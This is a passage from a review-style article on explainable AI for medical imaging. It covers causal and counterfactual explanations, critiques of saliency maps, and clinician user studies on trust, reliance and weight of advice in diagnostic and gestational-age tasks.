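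Singla and colleagues reported total effects of 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.89 for pleural effusion and 0.96 for oedema (fluid in the lungs). These values confirmed that the altered images had flipped the diagnoses. The concepts with the largest indirect effects matched the signs associated with each diagnosis in the medical literature. Units chosen at random had little effect.

TCAV picked the same ten concepts for each diagnosis as the mediation analysis did, in a slightly different order, so the mediation analysis mostly confirmed what a simpler method had already found. The agreement is reassuring about TCAV, but it doesn't show whether mediation analysis would have detected the instruments that TCAV missed in the endoscopy images.

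Because the concepts came from radiology reports, the analysis could not detect a shortcut that radiologists never write about. If a single hidden unit belonged to several findings, changing it to measure one would also change the others. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (2026) later proposed a method that includes a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, but tried it only on photographs of faces.

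Even a large indirect effect concerns only the model. In the patient, it is the fluid that blunts the angle.

### Switching findings on and off

In *Beyond Explanation* (October 2026), Thapa, Quest and colleagues tried to separate causal concepts from spurious ones by changing the concepts directly. They translated the internal features of existing image models into those of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on about 15 million medical images paired with text. This let them add a concept bottleneck, with 34 concepts for ovarian ultrasound, such as ascites (fluid in the abdomen), and ten for chest X-rays.

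When the model gives a wrong answer, a search algorithm looks for the fewest concepts that would correct it. The algorithm ranks the concepts by how strongly the score for the right answer responds to each one. It switches the top concept fully on or off, then tries every on-off combination of the top two, then of the top three (eight combinations), and so on. The first combination that produces the right answer is the explanation.

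If switching off concepts flips the diagnosis, the model's answer depends on those concepts, but they aren't necessarily spurious. The model may be using a genuine sign of disease, such as ascites, or a shortcut it has learned, such as a text annotation. The calculation looks the same in both cases, so someone with medical knowledge has to tell them apart.

The expert check is therefore important, but Thapa and colleagues describe it in a single sentence. Domain experts evaluated the ultrasound predictions and interventions on a separate group of patients. The researchers do not report how many experts took part or how often they agreed with the model. For the chest X-rays, the researchers compared the predictions with the original reports instead. Clinical experts had also helped choose the ultrasound concepts.

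The concept model also differs slightly from the model it is meant to explain. On the easier ultrasound test, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the original models, so it must reach some of its answers differently. This means that a concept that influences the concept model's answers might not influence the original model's.

The researchers used the successful corrections from the interventions to retrain the concept model's final layer. This raised accuracy slightly, from 74.0% to 75.3% on the harder ultrasound test and from 57% to 59% on chest X-rays. Accuracy on the easier ultrasound test did not change.

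### Counterfactual images from a generator

ReX and concept interventions work best when the model detects something. If it outputs "no tumour", masking parts of the scan cannot show where a tumour would be. A counterfactual image can show how the scan would have to differ for the model to output "tumour".

Most methods use a second AI model to produce this image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network creates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the images more realistic. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, now produce the most realistic results. During generation, the classifier's score pushes the image towards the other answer, while a penalty keeps it close to the original.

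However, the changes may reflect what the generator has learned rather than what the classifier uses. Suppose a generator has learned that healthy lungs usually belong to younger people. To turn "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia", it might clear the opacity and also make the ribs look younger. If the classifier's answer then changes, a physician cannot tell whether it responded to the lung, the ribs or both.

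A generator can also fail to draw the finding that needs explaining. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They found the direction in the compressed data for a concept such as "enlarged heart" and moved each image along it. The changes overlapped reasonably well with radiologists' markings for an enlarged heart (0.363, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all for lung nodules (0.0004). Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder could not rebuild such small details. A clinician who saw no change at the nodule might wrongly conclude that it didn't matter to the diagnosis.

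Researchers disagree about what counterfactual images are for. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* aims to show realistic changes between healthy and diseased patients, so it leaves out the classifier, which can steer the generator towards its own biases and shortcuts. But an auditor wants to see those biases, so the classifier has to influence the images. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), which creates healthy versions of mammograms, acknowledges that comparing a classifier's predictions on the original and generated images would reveal little about what the classifier has learned.

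### Counterfactual images without a generator

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the classifier and real scans. It starts with a scan that the classifier calls healthy:

1. ReX has already explained the training images that the classifier calls diseased. The method finds the diseased image most similar to the new scan.
2. It takes the brightness values of the pixels in that image's explanation.
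3. It places a small rectangle on the new scan, at the position where the explanation was centred in the other image. A clinician can choose a different place.
4. It shifts the pixels inside the rectangle gradually towards the stored values and reruns the classifier after each step.
5. If the answer does not change, it tries a larger rectangle. When the answer becomes "diseased", it stops and can smooth the edges.

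Nothing outside the chosen area changes, so a clinician knows which pixels changed the answer. In one example, the model had missed a tumour in a brain scan, and the altered image shows a small change that would have been enough to change the model's answer to "tumour".

Kelly and colleagues compared this method with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain images and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They counted a success only if the classifier's answer changed and the image stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, their method succeeded for 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images at fairly short distances, and beat both generators there. The generators did better on skin images when larger changes were allowed, sometimes by replacing the lesion with a completely different one.

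The GAN's altered images were also much more alike than the originals. This suggests that it had learned one way to flip the classifier's prediction and applied it to every patient's image, which is good evidence that a generator's tendencies can affect an explanation.

A test based on small changes favours a method designed to make small changes, so these results are weak evidence of which images doctors would find more useful. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested that. By default, their method takes the position of the rectangle from another patient's scan, so the rectangle shows that a change there is enough to flip the classification, but not that the classifier originally relied on that area. The changes the method can make also depend on which diseased images are in the collection.

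### Are saliency maps merely correlational?

In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue that a heatmap gives a physician "at best correlational information". In their example, a Grad-CAM++ heatmap for a breast cancer classifier links a region to the model's output without showing why that region supports the diagnosis. They prefer the counterfactual X-rays of GANterfactual because they think medical explanations should support intervention, since treatment aims to change the course of a disease.

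This goes too far as a claim about the model's output. A correlation comes from observing that two things occur together, whereas Grad-CAM calculates how the model's score would respond to small changes in its activations. ReX changes the image itself and reruns the model. Its responsibility scores can also be displayed as a heatmap, which is a saliency map built entirely from interventions.

How well a saliency map supports a causal claim depends on how the software made it. Grad-CAM provides weaker evidence than ReX because it averages the gradients, which can highlight locations the model did not use. This criticism applies more strongly to attention maps, which were a poor guide to the patches that mattered in chest X-rays. Maps that barely change after researchers randomise the model's weights provide even weaker evidence, since they contain little information about the model.

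Mattioli and Pelillo are right that a heatmap does not explain why a region matters. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (2026) gives the example of a heatmap around the edge of a lung nodule, where the model may have responded to spikes, lobes, an irregular margin or the texture. This example lacks the name of the feature rather than the causal link. A ReX patch comes from a causal test, but it does not name the feature either.

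The principle about intervention also counts against GANterfactual, because its images change the model's answer and not the disease. If an explanation must show how to change the disease, no explanation of a classifier is enough on its own.

Mattioli and Pelillo accept that importance scores may be enough for communicating a risk, but say that a decision to intervene needs more. The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy should come before explanation, because medicine often relies on treatments that have been shown to work before anyone understands why. Mattioli and Pelillo reply, with London's critics, that trust needs justification as well as accuracy. A physician checking a diagnosis of pneumonia can get that justification from knowing what drove the model's answer, without needing a theory of what caused the infection.

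### When the cause is a scanner marking

A classifier's causal structure is much simpler than a patient's. Chockler and colleagues treat every pixel as an independent cause of the answer, because covering one pixel leaves the others unchanged. In the body, one change leads to others. For example, antibiotics kill the bacteria, the fluid clears and the next X-ray looks different.

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to leave the ward, and the scanner prints a marking in the corner of every X-ray. Pneumonia is more common among these patients, so the model learns to output "pneumonia" when the marking is present. ReX would find that the corner alone is enough to produce this output, and that erasing the marking changes it to "no pneumonia". Both results would be correct causal explanations of the output, even though the marking has no effect on whether a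 patient has pneumonia.

The explanation would still be useful, because the physician would know to ignore the AI's answer and the developers could remove the markings and retrain the model. An ordinary heatmap over the corner might lead someone to suspect that the model relies on the marking, but erasing the marking and rerunning the model would confirm it. Mediation analysis would probably miss the problem, because radiologists have little reason to mention the marking in their reports.

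ReX could also miss the marking if the model had learned to answer "pneumonia" when it detected either the marking or the diseased lung. Masking only one would not change the answer, so each would have a responsibility of 1/2, and ReX might return only the patch of lung. The physician would then see a convincing explanation of a correct diagnosis. To find the marking, someone would have to look for other sufficient sets or cover the lung and run the model again. Otherwise, the model would keep diagnosing pneumonia in patients with healthy lungs whenever the hospital used the portable scanner.

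## Counterfactual and causal explanations rated against saliency maps

It is unclear whether counterfactual explanations, which show what would change a model's answer, are more useful to doctors than saliency maps. In the GANterfactual experiment, Mertes and colleagues showed people either counterfactual chest X-rays or saliency maps for the same pneumonia model. The counterfactual images did better on most measures, but only 8 of the 118 participants had any experience in health care. In two studies without images, clinicians rated importance scores higher than counterfactuals.

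### The GANterfactual experiment

Mertes and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish normal lungs from lungs with opacity, which they labelled "pneumonia". It classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. They chose not to improve it because they wanted to explain its mistakes as well as its correct answers. A generator then altered each X-ray to move it into the other class, which changed the classifier's answer for 94.7% of the test images.

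Before recruiting, the researchers calculated that they needed 111 people, 37 in each of three groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained 4% of the variation in scores. They recruited 122 through Clickworker, an online platform for paid tasks, and excluded four who had ignored the explanations or not taken the study seriously. The remaining 118 were 38.5 years old on average, and 43 of them had some experience with AI.

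The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three kinds of explanation:

- counterfactual X-rays
- saliency maps from LIME, which highlighted the five most important patches of the image
- heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the model's score back through the network to individual pixels.

Each participant saw only one of the three kinds of explanation, so the results show which group was more satisfied but not which explanation a person would choose if offered all three.

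Each participant worked through 12 X-rays. The AI had diagnosed six correctly and six wrongly, with equal numbers of "pneumonia" and "normal" answers. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual image or the heatmap. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the AI's, and then saw the AI's answer. They earned a bonus if they predicted at least two-thirds of its answers correctly.

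Afterwards, they described what they thought the AI paid attention to and completed questionnaires on satisfaction with the explanations, trust, emotions and self-efficacy. The trust score came from two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". Self-efficacy was measured by a single question about how confident they were that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future.

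The table gives the advantage of counterfactual images as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing the AI's reasoning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.58 | Not significant |
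| Self-efficacy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in own predictions of the AI | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Less anger | 0.83 | Not significant |
| More relaxation | 0.96 | Not significant |

Happiness did not differ significantly between the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the counterfactual group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the LIME group about 67% of the time (*d* = 0.64) and would be the better predictor about 86% of the time (*d* = 1.55).

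Mertes and colleagues claim in their abstract that counterfactuals beat both saliency methods on outcomes including trust and emotions, but for these two outcomes their results support the claim only against LRP. The trust comparison with LIME also contains an error. They report a *t* value of −0.29 and a *p* value of 0.07, but that *t* value would give a *p* value of about 0.77. If the *t* value is right, trust barely differed between the two methods, whereas a *p* value of 0.07 would leave open a modest difference.

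Participants in the LIME group trusted the AI about as much as those in the counterfactual group but were much worse at predicting its answers. Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust may not have been justified. Mattioli and Pelillo warn more generally against equating trust with user satisfaction.

### How the counterfactual images gave away the answer

The largest effect, on predicting the AI's answers, is also the least relevant to a clinic. Moving the slider cleared the lungs if the AI had answered "pneumonia" and clouded them if it had answered "normal", so participants could work out the answer from the direction of the change alone. A saliency map gave them no such clue because, as Mertes and colleagues point out, it highlights much the same areas whether the lungs are clear or cloudy.

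A physician using an AI assistant can already see its answer, so this advantage would disappear. The advantage may also have affected the questionnaire responses, because people who had predicted most of the answers correctly, and had been told so after every image, had good reason to feel relaxed, confident and satisfied.

The participants' descriptions of the AI's reasoning are better evidence that the images taught them something. Two annotators gave credit for descriptions that mentioned opacity or related features such as white areas or shadows. The counterfactual group did better, while the saliency map group often named organs or regions, including the spine, the abdomen and the armpits. But radiologists already know that pneumonia usually appears as opacity, so they would have less to learn from these images.

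Mertes and colleagues designed the counterfactual images for non-experts. They trained the generator to maximize the classifier's confidence in the opposite answer, which exaggerates the changes. They expect that experts might object to this and would need images closer to the point where the classifier's answer changes. They also think the advantage of counterfactuals depends partly on the disease, because opacity is a texture and counterfactuals might do less well when a diagnosis depends on where something is.

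The GANterfactual experiment is well designed and large enough for its purpose, but it is not evidence about clinicians. Only eight participants had health care experience, and they were spread over three groups. Ud Din and colleagues, in their review of clinicians' views, required that healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations, and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The experiment would receive that rating even if all eight were clinicians.

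### Clinicians' ratings of counterfactuals

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres to rate explanations of a risk model. The model used vital signs, laboratory results and other records, not images, to predict whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, the clinicians saw importance scores, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order. They rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to +2.

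| Average agreement | Importance scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The importance scores ranked first on all three, but by small margins. After adjustment for presentation order and other factors, clinicians trusted them more than counterfactuals by 0.17 points on a scale spanning four points. When the clinicians rated each type overall at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Of the 39 clinicians, 18 said they wanted to see several types together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

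The comparison also gave importance scores an advantage because they covered more variables, an average of 5.6 against 3.8 for the counterfactuals. The scores included the five most important variables plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. Clinicians may simply have preferred the explanation that contained more of the patient's data.

One of the counterfactuals shows how easily a clinician could misread this kind of explanation. The patient's predicted risk would have fallen below the threshold if their heart rate, breathing rate and the concentration of oxygen they were receiving had been lower and their blood pressure higher. The model had presumably learned that patients who need more oxygen are sicker. Turning down the oxygen would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient. This is the same confusion as in CHAI's sepsis example, but a counterfactual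 makes the mistake more tempting because it is phrased as a change someone could make.

In Germany, eight physicians from two epilepsy centres also preferred importance scores. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, gave them ten written case reports of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure. The physicians then rated three explanations of the AI's diagnosis, all written as sentences:

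- The attribution explanation gave two features of the case that supported the diagnosis.
- The counterfactual explanation said which features would have led to each of the other two diagnoses.
- The exclusion explanation said which features ruled out each of the other two diagnoses.

The physicians found the attribution explanations the most comprehensible and the most plausible. All three types were in words, so differences between charts and text cannot account for this result. But the attribution explanations were shorter, with one statement instead of two. The researchers had also made them more plausible by replacing any feature that medical experts did not consider relevant to the diagnosis with a less important one that the experts did consider relevant. They describe no such step for the counterfactuals. The physicians therefore rated an edited account of what had influenced the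 model, which may have been less faithful than the original.

These physicians seldom needed an explanation. In eight of the ten cases, all of them had reached the correct diagnosis before seeing one. Most would not have used any of the three types of explanation to explain a case to a colleague. In follow-up interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how certain the AI was.

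The clinicians' own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses, yet they gave low ratings to AI explanations that did the same. Clinicians may therefore not like an explanation just because it follows the form of their own reasoning, although much of the case for causal explanations in medicine assumes that they will.

The clinical scenario study reported in November 2026 offers some support for that case, because physicians and people standing in for patients valued causal explanations. However, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* reports that patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. If patients generally like counterfactuals more than doctors do, the GANterfactual results would overstate how satisfied doctors would be. People who value causal explanations in a scenario also may not prefer a counterfactual X-ray to a heatmap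 of the same scan.

Some radiologists prefer heatmaps to other explanations. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, asked ten British radiologists to stage lung cancer with a simulated AI. Each staged three patients, with a heatmap for the first, a plot of learned features for the second and a decision tree for the third. Six ranked the heatmap first and two the decision tree, but in interviews the radiologists expressed the strongest trust in the decision tree because it resembled clinical reasoning.

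The study had no counterfactual images, and the fixed order may have influenced the rankings. The heatmaps were mock-ups based on a radiologist's report, so they lacked the stray highlights that the prostate radiologists complained about. The study shows that radiologists like good heatmaps, which real models don't always produce.

Two older papers reportedly offer more relevant evidence of radiologists' preferences than the GANterfactual results. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, by Singla, Eslami and colleagues, radiology residents are said to have compared counterfactual chest X-rays with saliency maps. Two radiologists are said to have made a similar comparison in *Gifsplanation*, by Cohen and colleagues, though two readers are too few to represent a profession.

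### Why people might prefer a counterfactual image

People could prefer a counterfactual X-ray for reasons unrelated to causation, such as the extra information it contains. A heatmap marks a location, while a counterfactual image also shows what is there and whether the model counted it for or against pneumonia. Some of that difference came from how Mertes and colleagues displayed the saliency maps. LIME and LRP can also mark areas that count against an answer, but the researchers left those areas out because they had confused people in a pilot study.

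Another possibility is that people like an image that looks like an X-ray. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), a study with members of the public and medical students, found that the format of an explanation often mattered more than its content. But a realistic image does not necessarily explain the model better.

Novelty could also raise the ratings, because watching a lung clear as the slider moves is more engaging than watching colours appear, at least for the first 12 images. Familiarity may instead lead clinicians to favour importance scores, as two of the Dutch interviewees acknowledged.

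The remaining explanation is that people value knowing what would change the model's answer. To test this, researchers need a control image that is just as realistic and new but does not change the answer. Mertes and colleagues had already made such images when, as a technical check, they trained a second generator, an ordinary CycleGAN, which learns to turn normal X-rays into cloudy ones and vice versa without using the classifier. Only 37.75% of its images changed the classifier's answer. The other 62.25% could serve as the control, but they did not show participants any of this generator's images.

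An experiment could combine these images with those Kelly and colleagues make by altering a small rectangle of the scan. These edits are causal, but without smoothing they can leave hard edges that look unnatural.

| | Changes the model's answer | Leaves the model's answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like a real X-ray | GANterfactual image | CycleGAN image that failed to change the answer |
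| Looks edited | Altered rectangle that changes the answer | Rectangle of the same size, altered by the same amount in another place |

If people rated both images in the top row equally, they would be responding to realism or novelty, not causation. If they preferred the left image in both rows, the causal link would be the more likely reason. The researchers would have to use images that change the lung to a similar visible degree, because the CycleGAN images that failed may be the ones with the faintest changes.

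Participants can't tell from an altered X-ray alone whether the alteration changes the model's answer, so the screen would have to show the model's answers for both the original and the altered version. Every group, including one with ordinary saliency maps, should see the model's answer for the original, so that no explanation is rated higher just for revealing it. Another group could see a saliency map with the word "opacity" beside it. If this group were as satisfied as those with counterfactual images, ordinary saliency maps would probably be less satisfying because they don't name the finding.

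The participants should be radiologists, and each should see every kind of explanation, in random order and on different X-rays. Ratings alone would not show whether they understood the model, so they should also predict its answers on new X-rays without any explanation. Radiologists who had learned what drives the model's answers should predict them more accurately, whichever kind of explanation they liked most.

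## Trust and reliance measured separately in a gestational age study

A clinician can find an explanation interesting, trust the model less after seeing it, and still follow its advice as often as before. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured these responses separately in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Ten clinicians working in the UK estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images. The model's estimates made them much more accurate, but its explanations made some more accurate and others less accurate.

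### Estimating age by eye

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar took part online. Each estimated gestational age from 65 images of fetal heads, spread fairly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks. They did this three times, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. They rated their confidence in every estimate and answered questions about trust after the second and third stages.

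Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the results with a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye. Nicolson (2024), whose thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* first described the study, explains that the images were screenshots of unknown scale, which would have made measurements unreliable, and that the aim was to test AI where nobody takes measurements. So although the clinicians were well qualified in ultrasound, they had no training in this task. Without AI help, their estimates were wrong by 23.5 days on average, compared with 9.4 days for the model.

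### How a prototype model explains its estimate

The model is an adapted ProtoPNet, a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. These reference parts are called prototypes. The model works in four steps:

1. It divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each of the 49 patches with 128 numbers.
2. It compares every patch with every prototype, which is also a list of 128 numbers. During training, the software repeatedly replaces each prototype with the values of the most similar training patch, so there is always a real piece of ultrasound to display.
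3. For each prototype, it keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up, which gives a score for each of 13 age ranges. Most ranges are two weeks wide, and the one with the highest score is the estimate.

In symbols, the score for age range *k* is

$$\mathrm{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, \max_p\, s(z_p, q_j)$$

where $s(z_p, q_j)$ is the similarity between patch *p* and prototype *j*, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that prototype for that age range.

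Suppose the model has two prototypes, a piece of skull and a piece of brain, and their best matches in a new image have similarities of 4 and 3. For 28–30 weeks, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so the score is (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.9) = 4.7. For 30–32 weeks, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is (4 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.6) = 5.0. The model predicts 30–32 weeks, although both prototypes also raised the score for 28–30 weeks.

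The explanation displays the four prototypes that contributed most to the answer. *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot layout with one row per prototype. In each row, two pictures mark the relevant part of the training image, one with a heatmap and one with a box, and two more mark the matching part of the new image. The instructions summarised this as "this looks like that".

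Four prototypes would have explained only 43.1% of the original model's score on average. The researchers therefore set small weights to zero and retrained the final layer, which left 34 of the 65 prototypes. According to Nicolson and colleagues' supplementary notes, this raised the share explained by the four prototypes on screen to 78.5%.

A prototype explanation gives more information than a saliency map because it pairs the highlighted region with a patch it resembles. But it doesn't name a finding, so the clinician has to work out what the two patches have in common. It may also mislead about where the evidence is. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, note that the values a deep network computes for a patch can depend on pixels outside the displayed box, because they draw on a wide area of the image. Of the 101 papers they analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations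 based on image parts or whole cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

Prototype explanations can also be more convincing for one diagnosis than another. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist found a similar model's explanations satisfying for 89% of the breast masses it classified as malignant but only 50% of those it classified as benign.

### Accuracy and confidence

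| Average result | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error by 7.8 days, a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.008). The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (*p* = 0.6). Even with explanations, the clinicians did worse than the model alone.

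The significance test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test, which compares each clinician with themselves, suits this design better. A paired test on the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues publish gives a *p* value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of about 1.7 days. The study therefore can't rule out a useful average benefit or a small harm.

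Confidence rose significantly at both steps, but the explanations added only 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave fewer 3s and more 2s and 4s, which Nicolson and colleagues say suggests that these clinicians were using them to decide which estimates to believe. The others may have felt more confident just because they were doing the task for the third time.

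Clinicians spent 17.2 seconds on each image without an explanation and 19.6 seconds with one, a difference that was not significant. Such a small increase would suit a busy clinic, but two extra seconds is very little time to compare four pairs of image patches.

### Who improved and who got worse

In the 2022 pilot, a single clinician's error fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with the model's estimate, and by a further 0.8 days with explanations. The researchers had hoped to recruit 30 sonographers for the full study, which included ten clinicians. Their responses to explanations varied too much for one person's result to be a reliable guide. Six became more accurate and four less accurate, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6.

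The article gives detailed figures for five of them, numbered here as in the study:

| Clinician | Estimates within the model's range, before and after explanations | Change in error | View of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49%, then 98% | −7.1 days | They improved trust and understanding |
| 1 | 29%, then 37% | −7.1 days | They suggested where to look but were sometimes badly wrong |
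| 4 | 100%, then 100% | −1.1 days | They helped |
| 6 | 100%, then 100% | +0.4 days | Proof of accuracy would have been enough |
| 8 | 97%, then 69% | +4.4 days | They removed any interest in the model's view |

Clinician 0 probably improved mainly by following the model much more often. The model was far more accurate than the clinicians, so an explanation that persuaded them to agree with the model would have reduced their errors even if it taught them nothing about the image. Persuasion explains less of clinician 1's improvement, since that clinician still disagreed with the model on most images.

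Clinician 8 reported no longer revealing the model's predictions. This was presumably true for only some images, because agreement remained fairly high. For this clinician, the third stage partly measured the effect of no longer seeing the model's advice.

Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. The correlation between agreeing that they were helpful and the change in error was −0.74 (*p* = 0.014), where a negative change means a smaller error. Clinicians seem to have had some sense of whether the explanations were helping them, although earlier studies found self-reports a poor guide to behaviour. The free-text comments were less informative. For example, Clinician 9, whose accuracy fell most, wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its answer.

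Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that could predict who would benefit. They tested 47, including age, experience, familiarity with heatmaps and earlier opinions of the model. Only three were significantly associated with the change in error, and all three were opinions of the explanations collected after the final stage. These results need confirmation, because 47 independent tests would produce two or three significant results by chance.

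The failure to find a predictor is also weak evidence that none exists. With ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Years of experience had a correlation of −0.37, which would matter in practice if a larger study confirmed it.

The list omits one promising candidate, which is how inaccurate each clinician was before seeing the explanations. The standard deviation of errors between clinicians fell from 6.6 days to 4.2. Together with the ten individual changes, these figures imply a correlation of about −0.8 between a clinician's error in the second stage and the later change in that error, so the least accurate clinicians tended to improve most. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually bad round tends to precede a better one. But clinicians who had been ignoring a good model also had the most to gain from anything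 that made them reconsider.

For a hospital, this variation between clinicians matters more than the small average gain. Nicolson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act expects tools for interpreting high-risk systems to support human oversight, but these explanations made some clinicians less accurate. They suggest looking for formats that work consistently for everyone before trying to personalise explanations.

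### Opposite changes in trust

Average trust did not change significantly when explanations were added. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell by 0.3 points (*p* = 0.45), and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose by 0.6 (*p* = 0.084). Nicolson's thesis describes this as a reduction in trust, but the later article reports no significant effect, which is the better interpretation given that there were ten questionnaires.

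Yet the averages conceal a split. The supplementary tables give separate results for the four clinicians who found the explanations helpful and the six who did not:

| Average agreement (1 to 5), before and after explanations | Found them helpful (4) | Did not (6) |
|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm | 3.00, then 3.25 | 3.50, then 2.83 |
| I distrust the algorithm | 3.00, then 2.75 | 2.17, then 3.33 |
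| The algorithm's estimates were accurate | 3.25, then 3.50 | 4.17, then 2.83 |
| I would be comfortable using machine learning for gestational age in my practice | 4.50, then 3.00 | 4.17, then 3.83 |

The third row shows that the six clinicians who disliked the explanations came to regard the model's estimates as less accurate, even though the estimates were identical in both stages. These groups are tiny, and the researchers formed them using opinions from the end of the study, so the table can't show that unhelpful explanations caused the loss of trust. It does show that a finding of "no significant change" doesn't mean nobody's trust changed.

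The last row doesn't fit the pattern, since willingness to use such models fell most among the people who had found the explanations helpful. Across all ten clinicians, average willingness fell from 4.30 to 3.50 (*p* = 0.046). The article dates the first rating to the beginning of the study, while the supplement places ratings with the same average after the second stage. If the article is right, the clinicians may have become less willing before they saw any explanations.

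### Weight of advice

Counting how often clinicians agree with a model is a crude way to measure reliance, because they might have given the same answer without it. Researchers who study how people use advice often calculate the weight of advice instead:

$$\mathrm{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and she changes her estimate to 213. She has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13/20 = 0.65. Staying at 200 would give 0, and adopting the model's estimate would give 1. A negative value means she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means she went past it.

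*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only common measure of reliance that extends to numerical estimates. The others count how often people switch answers, so they would miss a change in an estimate from 200 to 213.

The formula becomes unstable when the two estimates are close together. If the sonographer starts at 219 days and moves to 223, the weight of advice is 4, although she has changed her estimate by only four days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the initial estimate was less than a week from the model's. A more basic reason to exclude them, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, is that when someone already agrees with the AI, their answer cannot show whether they relied on it.

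The average weight of advice was 0.65 when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the explanation, again not a significant difference (*p* = 0.58). On average, clinicians moved their estimates about two-thirds of the way towards the model's, with or without explanations.

### When reliance was appropriate

A high weight of advice is desirable only if the advice is good. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, researchers can check whether the AI was correct, but an estimated age is almost never exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's estimate with the clinician's first estimate to avoid choosing an arbitrary margin of error.

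In this study, a clinician counts as having relied on the model if their final estimate is any closer to the model's than their initial one was. Relying on the model when its estimate was no more accurate than the clinician's initial one is over-reliance, and not relying on it when its estimate was more accurate is under-reliance. All other cases count as appropriate reliance.

The sonographer who moved from 200 to 213 days relied on the model, because the distance between their estimates shrank from 20 days to 7. Whether she was right to do so depends on the true age:

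| True age | Initial error | Model's error | Final error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 15 | 5 | 2 | Appropriate reliance |
| 205 days | 5 | 15 | 8 | Over-reliance |
| 209 days | 9 | 11 | 4 | Over-reliance |

The first two rows work as intended. In the third, the sonographer's estimate became more accurate, but the change still counts as over-reliance because the model was slightly further from the truth than her initial estimate. Nicolson and colleagues define over-reliance by whether the behaviour was justified, not by whether the estimate improved. But when two estimates err in opposite directions, a compromise is often better than either, so a sensible clinician might well move towards a slightly less accurate model.

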